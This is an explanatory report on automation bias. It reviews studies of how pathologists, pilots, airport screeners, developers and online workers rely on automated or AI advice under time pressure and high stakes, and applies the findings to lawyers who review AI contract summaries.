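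Attention can also fail during the check. Parasuraman and Manzey's account includes people who look at the relevant information but do not process it carefully. A lawyer who checks a contract while listening to a conference call may spend the full 12 minutes but be much less likely to notice the error. If the chance of noticing it, d, falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected gain from the check falls from $800 to $200, even though the time sheet shows the same work.

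Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, report that automation bias has more to do with mental load than with multitasking itself. The harder a system's output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. A lawyer with one contract to review and no other work might still accept the summary if checking it means keeping track of three nested definitions.

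Romeo and Conti connect this to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people try to minimise mental effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It also suggests that people may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. These explanations make it harder to separate bias from reasoned choice, because mental effort is part of c. A shortcut becomes a bias when the stakes justified the effort that the person skipped.

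### First versions and polished text

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In the hospital-bed deal, a lawyer might read the table entry "change of control: direct sale of supplier only" before opening the contract. The termination clause would then seem to confirm the entry, and the lawyer might not look up the definition eleven pages earlier.

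Researchers often measure the influence of advice by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first says 30, receives advice of 50 and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a related statistical model to study 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier figure.

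This effect is sizeable but not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues explain that a weight of about 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's first estimate. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. The AI also improved the experts' performance overall. However, experts abandoned a correct earlier assessment after receiving inaccurate AI advice at a rate of about 7 per cent, which is clearer evidence of bias.

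Pathologists with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI depended on it more, so a lawyer's confidence in a reviewed summary may partly reflect the summary itself. Deal lawyers who start with the summary could be more exposed to anchoring because, unlike the pathologists, who had already made their own estimates, they have no earlier reading to return to. Estimates of tumour cells can't show how large that difference is.

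Professionals may check a summary less carefully when they welcome its conclusion. Romeo and Conti describe how confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, can lead people to over-rely on a system whose output matches their views. A team that has spent three months on an acquisition has a motive to accept a finding of "no material customer risk" and to question a finding of a serious problem.

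Polished writing may also reassure readers, though there is less evidence for this. A clear memo with precise clause references was a reasonable sign that the junior lawyer who wrote it had read the contract. A language model can write equally clear prose without having received the side letter. Readers who learned to trust polish in human work may therefore set p too low for a model's summary.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites research in which people given fluent AI assistance felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. That finding is about learning rather than catching errors, so it only hints at why a lawyer might feel no need to open the contract. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, people can also get the impression that oversight is unnecessary from an interface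 that demands no effort or an employer that treats AI output as authoritative.

### Assuming that somebody else has checked

A partner who receives a table from an associate may assume that the associate checked it against the contracts. If that check caught four errors in five, only 0.4 per cent of the entries are still wrong. The expected gain from the partner's own check is then $160, only $40 more than its normal cost of $120. The company's general counsel, who assumes that both lawyers checked, would put the remaining error rate at 0.08 per cent and the expected gain from another check at $32.

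Both estimates are sensible if the assumptions are true. If nobody has opened the contract, the error rate is still 2 per cent and a check by any of them is worth $800. The associate can in turn assume that the partner will catch any mistake later, and then each relies on a check that the other never makes. These figures also overstate how many errors repeated review catches, because they treat the checks as independent. Two lawyers who follow the same link will both miss a document that it doesn't lead to.

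Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané developed the idea in the 1960s to explain why a witness to an emergency is less likely to help when other people are present. Contract review is very different, since a lawyer has an assigned role and a professional duty. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person may not prevent it. This does not show that team members relied on each other to check, since they might each have trusted the machine.

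### Is it bias or sensible reliance?

Much of what researchers call automation bias could be sensible use of a tool that is usually right. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, and will miss some failures even when dividing their attention as well as possible. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

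*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts such a comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. For at least part of the experiment, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply being efficient. But the best monitoring strategy in that model does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas a lower p makes a check less valuable in the inequality above. Whether researchers find bias therefore depends partly on the standard they choose.

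*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best experimental support for the objection. The researchers asked online workers to find which of four exits from a maze was correct, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. People in a pilot study got 83.5 per cent right without the AI, so accepting every suggestion would not improve accuracy. The researchers then varied how hard it was to check a suggestion and how much a correct answer paid.

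People solving mazes with an AI's help accepted more of its wrong suggestions when the maze was larger and therefore harder to solve. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer if the AI also highlighted its route, because they could see where the route went through a wall. A written list of turns took more effort to follow and did not have this benefit. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion. In another test, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

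We would expect these changes if people weighed the effort of a check against its benefit. They show that over-reliance is not a fixed habit, but they don't show that people check as much as they should, because someone who underestimates p tenfold will also check more when the reward rises. The workers were also solving puzzles for small sums, with everything they needed on the screen.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more direct test. It compares a person's results with those of two ideal decision-makers, one unconstrained and one who must follow the AI in disagreements as often as the person does. A person who does worse than the second is following the AI in the wrong cases, whatever their overall level of reliance. For example, if two lawyers each check 60 of 300 entries, the one who chooses the largest and most unusual contracts uses the time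 much better than the one who works alphabetically.

A lawyer who accepts all 300 entries from a tool with a 2 per cent error rate will be right about 294 of them and miss all six errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as compliance, not appropriate reliance, even if it improves performance. *From Process to Evidence* recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. This lawyer would score 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second. Yet if each error would cost only $500, a check would be worth $8 and accepting everything would be the right policy. A fair test of reliance therefore has to include the stakes and the cost of checking as well as both rates.

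The rational account is weakest at explaining cases in which checking takes almost no effort. Skitka's participants made errors even though accurate gauges were on the same screen as the faulty aid. Looking at the gauges would have taken some attention from their other tasks, but it is hard to believe that skipping the glance was the better choice every time.

Researchers could ask lawyers on a deal team to estimate the tool's error rate for each type of contract, then compare the estimates with a measured rate. They could also vary how much time the lawyers have, as several experiments on automated advice have done. Given a spare hour, lawyers who had skipped a check worth $800 to make one worth $1,000 would probably go back to it, while those who believe the tool errs once in 500 entries would still skip it.

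## Does time pressure increase reliance on automated advice?

Time pressure increased people's reliance on automated advice in some experiments, but left it unchanged or reduced it in others. Part of the difference may depend on whether people saw the advice before or after working out their own answer, because people in a hurry tend to keep the first answer they have. Greater reliance doesn't always lead to worse results, since a hurried person with a fairly accurate aid often does better than one without. Most of the experiments use tasks that take seconds or a few minutes, so their results may not hold for a deal that lasts for weeks.

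### How researchers measure reliance

When a task has a numerical answer, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose an associate guesses that a buyer needs consent under 20 contracts, an AI tool reports 60, and the associate settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75.

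This number measures how far the associate moved toward the advice, not whether moving was a mistake. If the buyer needs 55 consents, the associate's error shrank from 35 to 5. If the buyer needs 25, the error grew from 5 to 25. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so a higher weight under time pressure doesn't by itself prove over-reliance.

The formula gives no result when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It also gives a negative number when someone moves away from the advice, and a number above 1 when someone overshoots it. Some researchers therefore use a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

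normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The associate who moves from 20 to 50 still scores 0.75. But an associate who distrusts the tool and moves from 20 to 10 scores 10 / (50 + 10), or about 0.17, as if the advice had slightly persuaded them.

When people must choose an answer, such as whether a contract requires consent, researchers count how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Accepting wrong advice does not always show reliance, because a person may make the same mistake independently. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the advice and counting only the cases where the two differ.

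### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts assess 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The average normalised weight the experts gave the AI estimate was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

The researchers also counted how often the AI led an expert from a right answer to a wrong one. They treated an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38.

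The study's automation bias rate of about 7 per cent comes from those 38 harmful switches. The countdown did not make them more frequent, as 19 occurred in each set of 280 judgements, timed and untimed.

The 7 per cent is a share of all AI-assisted judgements, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among judgements with wrong advice must be higher. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, for example, it would have given wrong advice 140 times, and the experts would have made a harmful switch in 27 per cent of those cases. A lawyer who wants to know how often people follow a wrong summary needs the rate among judgements with wrong advice.

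The harmful switches did lead to larger errors under time pressure. Those final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but they did not test the difference for statistical significance. With only 19 cases in each group, the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

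Across all the images, the experts were more accurate with the AI. Working alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The hurried experts with AI were more accurate than the unhurried experts without it, even though they gave the advice more weight. But the AI round always came second and used the same images, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

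The two-week gap also makes the weights harder to interpret. An expert who ignored the AI might still say 30 per cent the first time and 35 the second, because the task is difficult. If the AI's estimate was 50, that expert would score 5 / (15 + 5), or 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, so some of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 could come from this variation rather than greater trust in the AI. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much.

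The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in those cases and 0.30 when it was further from the truth. This suggests that the experts did not simply defer to the AI, although they might have corrected some poor first estimates just by looking at the image again.

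### Luggage screeners who stop searching early

Tumour estimates show how far people move toward advice, but not how much evidence they look at before deciding. Experiments on airport luggage are more informative about that. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others had an automated aid with high or low reliability.

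Time pressure harmed the performance of people who worked without the aid. It also harmed people who had the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came after. An aid can therefore offset some of the harm from a short inspection, but in these experiments it did so only when people had already looked for themselves.

In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If time pressure had made them accept nearly all of the highly reliable aid's advice, their results should have moved closer to the aid's. But Rieger and Manzey found no improvement in overall performance under time pressure, which is some evidence against a large increase in reliance.

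In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) then measured the search itself. Forty-five novices briefly saw each whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse while looking for a gun or a knife. One group had ten seconds per image and the other had five. Both groups had an aid for half of the images. The aid was right 85 per cent of the time, and its result appeared before the search began.

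People with ten seconds classified 90.4 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 83.7 per cent for people with five. Most of the difference came from missed weapons rather than false alarms.

The mouse movements help explain the misses. People could stop searching as soon as they found a weapon, so they uncovered more of the image when a bag was safe. When they had ten seconds, they uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of a safe bag than of a bag with a weapon. With five seconds, the difference fell to 16.8 points, mainly because they gave up sooner on the safe bags. The aid also shortened the search, reducing the difference from 22.0 to 18.0 points.

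Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that time pressure increased dependence on the aid, since the aid's effect was not detectably larger in the five-second group. But time pressure and the aid each made people settle for less evidence that a bag was safe. A deal team using an AI tool under a deadline could therefore search less for both reasons, even if the deadline did not make the team trust the tool more.

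Time pressure also made accuracy depend on where the weapon was. In each half of the experiment, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in its usual quarter than when it was elsewhere, while people with ten seconds were equally accurate wherever it was. A hurried lawyer might similarly find a change-of-control clause in a licence but miss the side letter filed with general correspondence.

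This study has two limits as a test of automation bias. The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3 per cent of images without it to 86.3 per cent with it, so people had good reason not to depend on it. It also missed only one weapon, near the end of each block of 60 images, which is too few to show how often people fail to notice what an aid leaves out. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others found greater dependence, but with much harsher time limits that may have left people little choice.

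### Does it matter who answers first?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the order of advice more directly. They asked online workers to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI suggested the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong suggestions that people accepted.

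In an experiment with 159 participants, timers appeared in alternate five-minute blocks. Among people who saw the AI's suggestion before answering, over-reliance was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who had worked with a timer tended to keep the same pace after it disappeared, so the blocks without timers were no longer a fair comparison.

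The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 316 participants worked for 20 minutes with either timers throughout or no timers. With timers, over-reliance rose significantly, from 41 to 59 per cent, among people who saw the suggestion first. Among those who answered before seeing it, over-reliance rose from 36 to 44 per cent, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal change.

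The extra over-reliance reduced accuracy surprisingly little. People who saw the suggestion first took 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them, while their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. Among people without AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. At those speeds, people with AI could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with timers, compared with 16 without. Losing that much accuracy for the extra speed may be worthwhile for a deal team with more documents than it can read, unless one of the additional mistakes is in a very important contract.

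Over-reliance also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Those who over-relied in one half of the session usually did so in the other half too. Under time pressure, the participants who had over-relied least in the first ten minutes did better in the next ten than either the AI alone or people without AI. Personality questionnaire scores had only weak and statistically uncertain links to over-reliance.

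In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a study of decision support in emergency medicine, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer anchoring as an explanation for the effects of time pressure in two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task and found that people moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had made a first decision, and found that people with more time were more likely to change their minds and agree with the AI. In both experiments, people with less time tended to keep the answer they already had.

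Swaroop and colleagues report that in the experiment by Cao's team, less time to study the problem had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time for the final decision usually reduced it. A deal deadline can shorten either stage. An associate may have only five minutes to read a contract before comparing it with the summary, or may read it carefully and then have only five minutes to settle a disagreement with the tool. Cao's result suggests that in the second case the associate would often keep their own reading, even if the tool was right.

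In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) also had people answer first, but their results fit this explanation less well. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw which words had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

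For some reviews, people earned their bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took only 20 seconds on average. In both groups with explanations, people under the time limit became less likely to accept correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. The change was largest, and statistically significant, with ChatGPT's explanations. ChatGPT had written these to support whichever verdict it was given, so they could sound reasonable even when the verdict was wrong.

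Haduong and Smith's results suggest that time pressure made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. If people had simply deferred to the AI more often, they would also have accepted more of the right advice. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so in the timed reviews. Each person judged only eight reviews under the time limit, four of them with wrong advice, so the individual scores are based on very few decisions.

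The table compares the experiments by when people saw the advice.

| Study | Advice appeared | Change under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image | Weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but harmful switches did not become more frequent |
| Rieger and colleagues | Before the search | No detectable change in dependence |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | Before the answer | Over-reliance rose from 51 to 56 per cent, not significant |
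| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Before the answer | Over-reliance rose from 41 to 59 per cent |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | After a first answer | Over-reliance rose from 36 to 44 per cent, marginal |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | With explanations, people accepted less right advice and more wrong advice |

If hurried people always kept the first answer, reliance would rise when the advice came first and fall when it came second. The studies in the table support the first prediction reasonably well, except for the luggage study. There is little support for the second, and it comes mainly from Cao's experiment. The evidence that time pressure increases reliance is therefore stronger for a deal lawyer who opens the summary before the contract.

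### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Deal deadlines come with a lot of money at stake, which might make people more careful and offset some of the effect of time pressure. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, which supports this idea. Haduong and Smith found much less benefit. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer as well as gain 50 cents for each right one, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

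In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that higher stakes could increase over-reliance. He asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group expected a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected £4.50, faced a stricter accuracy target and read that the disease was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses and was no more accurate overall.

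In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. Each additional standard deviation of decision time went with roughly triple the odds of doing so (odds ratio 3.09). In Johnson's model, the odds ratio for the high-stakes group is 0.32 times as large, or about 0.99, which means there was practically no relationship. These estimates imply only that longer deliberation no longer went with better resistance to wrong advice, although Johnson describes people as deferring more to it the longer they deliberated.

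It is also unclear whether the higher-stakes group felt that more was at stake, since both groups on average gave the task the top rating for importance. The two groups reported similar trust in the AI, and the difference in their over-reliance was modest for such a small sample.

These results may differ from those of the maze experiments because of whether people could check the advice. Someone who traces a route through a maze can see whether it crosses a wall, but someone who studies a hotel review for another minute may still not know whether it is fake. Johnson similarly suggests that his task left people unsure of their own judgement, so they deferred to the AI. Contract review can resemble either task. A reviewer can check the advice when the relevant clause is in an open document, but if the answer depends on a side letter that nobody has found, thinking carefully about the licence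 will not reveal what the letter contains.

### Developers with one hour or four

The experiment closest to real professional work comes from software development. For *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens.

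The researchers wanted a measure of reliance that covers a whole job, not just one decision. They divided each recording into steps and had a language model, GPT-5.2, estimate how many steps an average developer would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the developer took and m is the estimated number without AI. If a developer took 150 steps on a job that would otherwise have needed 250, the score is 0.4.

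Developers with one hour had an average score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those with four hours, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group used AI in 16.4 per cent of their steps, compared with 9.7 per cent for the four-hour group. They also used its output with little or no change in 25.6 per cent of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9 per cent, and rejected it less often.

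The evidence that a deadline increases reliance over hours as well as seconds is weaker than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, and used the two time limits to test whether their score could detect the increase. Equal scores would have given them reason to doubt the measure rather than the effect. More familiar measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI, differed in the same direction, but not significantly. GPT-5.2 also did much of the classification, and human judges agreed with its labels about 80 per cent of the time.

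The study also measures how much developers relied on AI, not whether they relied on it too much. A developer with a quarter of the time may be right to delegate more, just as a lawyer may be right to use an AI summary for a minor lease. To test whether reliance reduced understanding, the researchers asked developers ten questions about how their own application worked. People with higher offloading scores tended to answer slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak in a group of 40 to rule out chance. It strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers excluded 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Some of those 11 had used AI to learn to build features they did not know how to code.

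Padmakumar and colleagues call the earlier evidence for an effect of time pressure robust, citing studies by Rosbach's and Swaroop's teams among others. But Swaroop's team found a significant increase in only one of its two experiments, and Rosbach's team calls the previous findings mixed. Rosbach's team cites Rieger and Manzey's 2020 study as evidence of less reliance under time pressure, but that study's abstract reports effects on performance and does not mention a fall in reliance. A deal team that wants to base a policy on one of these results should read the original paper rather than a later summary.

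### From seconds to days

A deal deadline limits the total time for a set of documents and lets the team decide how to divide it, whereas a laboratory countdown limits the time for each item. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about pathologists, who in practice feel pressure from the number of specimens rather than from a time limit on each one. Participants in their study could not save four seconds on an easy image and use them on a hard one, but a lawyer can skip ten standard leases and spend two hours on a patent licence. The same shortage of time may therefore do less harm in a deal if the team divides its time well.

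In the pathology and puzzle experiments, the evidence was on the screen beside the advice, and a time limit made people study it less thoroughly. In a deal, by contrast, a lawyer may never open the contract. The lawyer then makes no first estimate, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice. Researchers studying deal teams would learn more by recording which documents people open, and by planting errors in the summaries and counting how many go uncorrected.

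The size of the laboratory effects is therefore a poor guide to how lawyers would behave. In logic puzzles, over-reliance rose from 41 to 59 per cent, but a deadline may not have the same effect on the review of 300 contracts. Most participants were novices or online workers with no professional duty. The pathologists, who were experts, did not make harmful switches more often under time pressure.

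Some behaviour seems more likely to carry over because it doesn't depend on a time limit of a few seconds. Screeners with little time settled for a less complete search when they found nothing, and did better where they expected to find something. A lawyer can do both over several days by ending a data room search after checking the obvious folders. The advantage of seeing the source before the summary could also last longer than a few minutes, although a lawyer who returns to a disputed clause the next day has more chance to reconsider than someone facing an on-screen countdown.

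Extra time may not help immediately. Swaroop's participants kept working fast after their timers disappeared. If lawyers behave the same way, a team that gets signing postponed by a week might keep reviewing at the old pace.

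## What have aviation, airport security and medicine learned about automation bias?

Wrong automated advice causes different errors among pilots, airport screeners and doctors, and experience only partly protects them. In flight simulators, people often acted on a false warning or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, even though accurate instruments were available. Airport screeners mostly recognised false alarms but still missed more knives when an alarm drew their attention to another part of the bag. Doctors sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. A lawyer who reviews AI summaries could make any of these errors, and would usually get feedback later and find checking harder.

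### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka had 80 undergraduates use a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft reached a marked point on a map.

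The aid announced these events and told the students which button to press. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and for the other six gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions, while 23 per cent followed all six.

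Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages. However, Skitka's own discussion gives the students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, while her averages imply 59 per cent. The overall scores fit 59 per cent, so the 65 per cent may be the rate for wrong instructions, reported in the wrong place.

The aid still improved the total score by about five events in 100. Students with the aid made 11.2 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, and 6.2 fewer on the remaining 12. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five. But this calculation treats all events as equally important. A deal team that avoids eleven errors in minor leases but makes six more in its main customer contracts is probably worse off.

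Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors well. On average, the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. In terms of the inequality p × d × L > c, they overestimated p, the chance of an error, and still failed to check.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to make fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but the negative sign supports the reading here.) None of these correlations establishes a cause, because the students answered the questions after the flights. Someone who had caught several wrong instructions would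 report that the aid gave more of them.

A second experiment, with 144 students, also tested crews and training. The averages were somewhat lower, at 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six each.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

The students had only two short practice flights, so professionals may behave differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

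Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could help them identify an engine fire. When the alerting system displayed a false fire warning, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

Acting on one warning could be sensible, since a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, but these pilots broke a rule they accepted. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

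Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain some of this behaviour. A pilot who hasn't followed the instruments closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the computer is wrong. A partner who joins a deal two days before signing could make much the same assumption about a summary that seems odd.

The equipment also appears to affect what crews do. Aviation Today reports that, in a study by other researchers, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists. A general readiness to shut down engines would not explain that difference.

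### Did people dismiss the instruments or never look?

A person who follows a wrong instruction may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked for it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing.

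Each student made 18 choices. The scenario varied the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a general preference for the computer would give a positive average. The average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no significant difference.

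A second scenario involved a warning about a car's oil pressure. For half of the 69 students, the recommendation to stop the car came from the computer, and for the other half it came from the gauges. The average was again almost zero, at −0.01.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they failed to check them, not because they checked and then preferred the computer. If the same is true of lawyers, the greater danger is that they never open the contract, since a lawyer who sees a summary beside a clause that contradicts it should usually weigh the two sensibly.

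The pilots' questionnaire is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. The pilots also gave sensible answers on paper, but did the opposite in the simulator. Skitka's students may have made good choices partly because they were responding to a written scenario, which stated how reliable each source was and didn't require them to notice a gauge while doing something else.

The averages also hide differences between people. In the aeroplane scenario, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students tended to favour the gauges and others the computer. Students who scored as more closed-minded on a personality test followed the computer more often, but the correlation was weak (0.26).

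### Screeners and the wrong part of the bag

A wrong alert can do harm even when a person checks and rejects it, because it affects where they look. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds per bag to search realistic colour X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be a bomb.

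Every screener saw 534 bags in the main test. The detector correctly flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all 32 wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife in a different part of the image from the alarm, an error that Huegli and colleagues call a miscue. A third group got half of each kind.

Knife detection was about 8 percentage points lower when the detector produced miscues. Guns are easier to recognise, and the group with only miscues found about as many as the group with no miscues, but the mixed group found significantly fewer guns.

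The drop may have been much larger than 8 points for knives that came with a miscue. Each screener saw 32 knives, but only 16 came with a miscue in one group and eight in the other. If miscues did not affect the remaining knives, an overall drop of 8 points would mean a drop of 16 points for miscued knives in the first group and 32 in the second. These are rough estimates, since frequent miscues could have changed how people searched every bag.

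Blind trust in the detector is unlikely to explain why screeners missed the knife. They accepted wrong alarms much less often than correct ones, and the miscue-only group accepted the fewest. All three groups rated their trust in the detector at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many screeners must therefore have correctly rejected the alarm and then missed the knife.

Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may make people stop searching, but response times did not differ significantly between the groups. Screeners may instead have spent too long on the red frame and had too little time left for the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues point out that eye-tracking could help settle which explanation is right.

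The screeners also knew the detector looked only for explosives, so it gave them no reason to think a bag was free of knives. A contract tool could have a similar side effect. Suppose it looks only for change-of-control terms and highlights a harmless clause about the sale of a subsidiary. The lawyer reads the clause, rightly dismisses it and moves on to the next contract without noticing an exclusivity clause two pages later. This would count as a success in a study that measured only how often lawyers accept wrong flags.

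The mixed group did no better than the miscue-only group, even though it saw half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues think the miscue-only group may have learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign of a weapon elsewhere. The mixed group had no such rule to learn. False flags from a contract tool are unlikely to follow such a useful rule.

About 24 per cent of the bags in the experiment contained a prohibited item. Real prohibited items are extremely rare at airports, which raise the share to about 2 to 4 per cent by inserting test images and running covert tests. People detect rare targets less well, so Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at a real checkpoint. Serious problems in a data room are usually rare too, so lawyers may face the same difficulty.

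### Doctors and wrong advice

Radiologists face a similar problem when software marks possible cancers on an image. Huegli and colleagues cite two analyses of breast cancer detection, by Alberdi's team and Kunar's, in which marks in the right place helped radiologists more than marks in the wrong place. The effect was larger than the one on airport screeners.

Most medical research on automation bias concerns advice rather than marks on an image. A common measure is how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates between 6 and 11 per cent. The studies behind that range mainly involved choices between distinct options, and few used images, but the rate of about 7 per cent among the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study falls within it.

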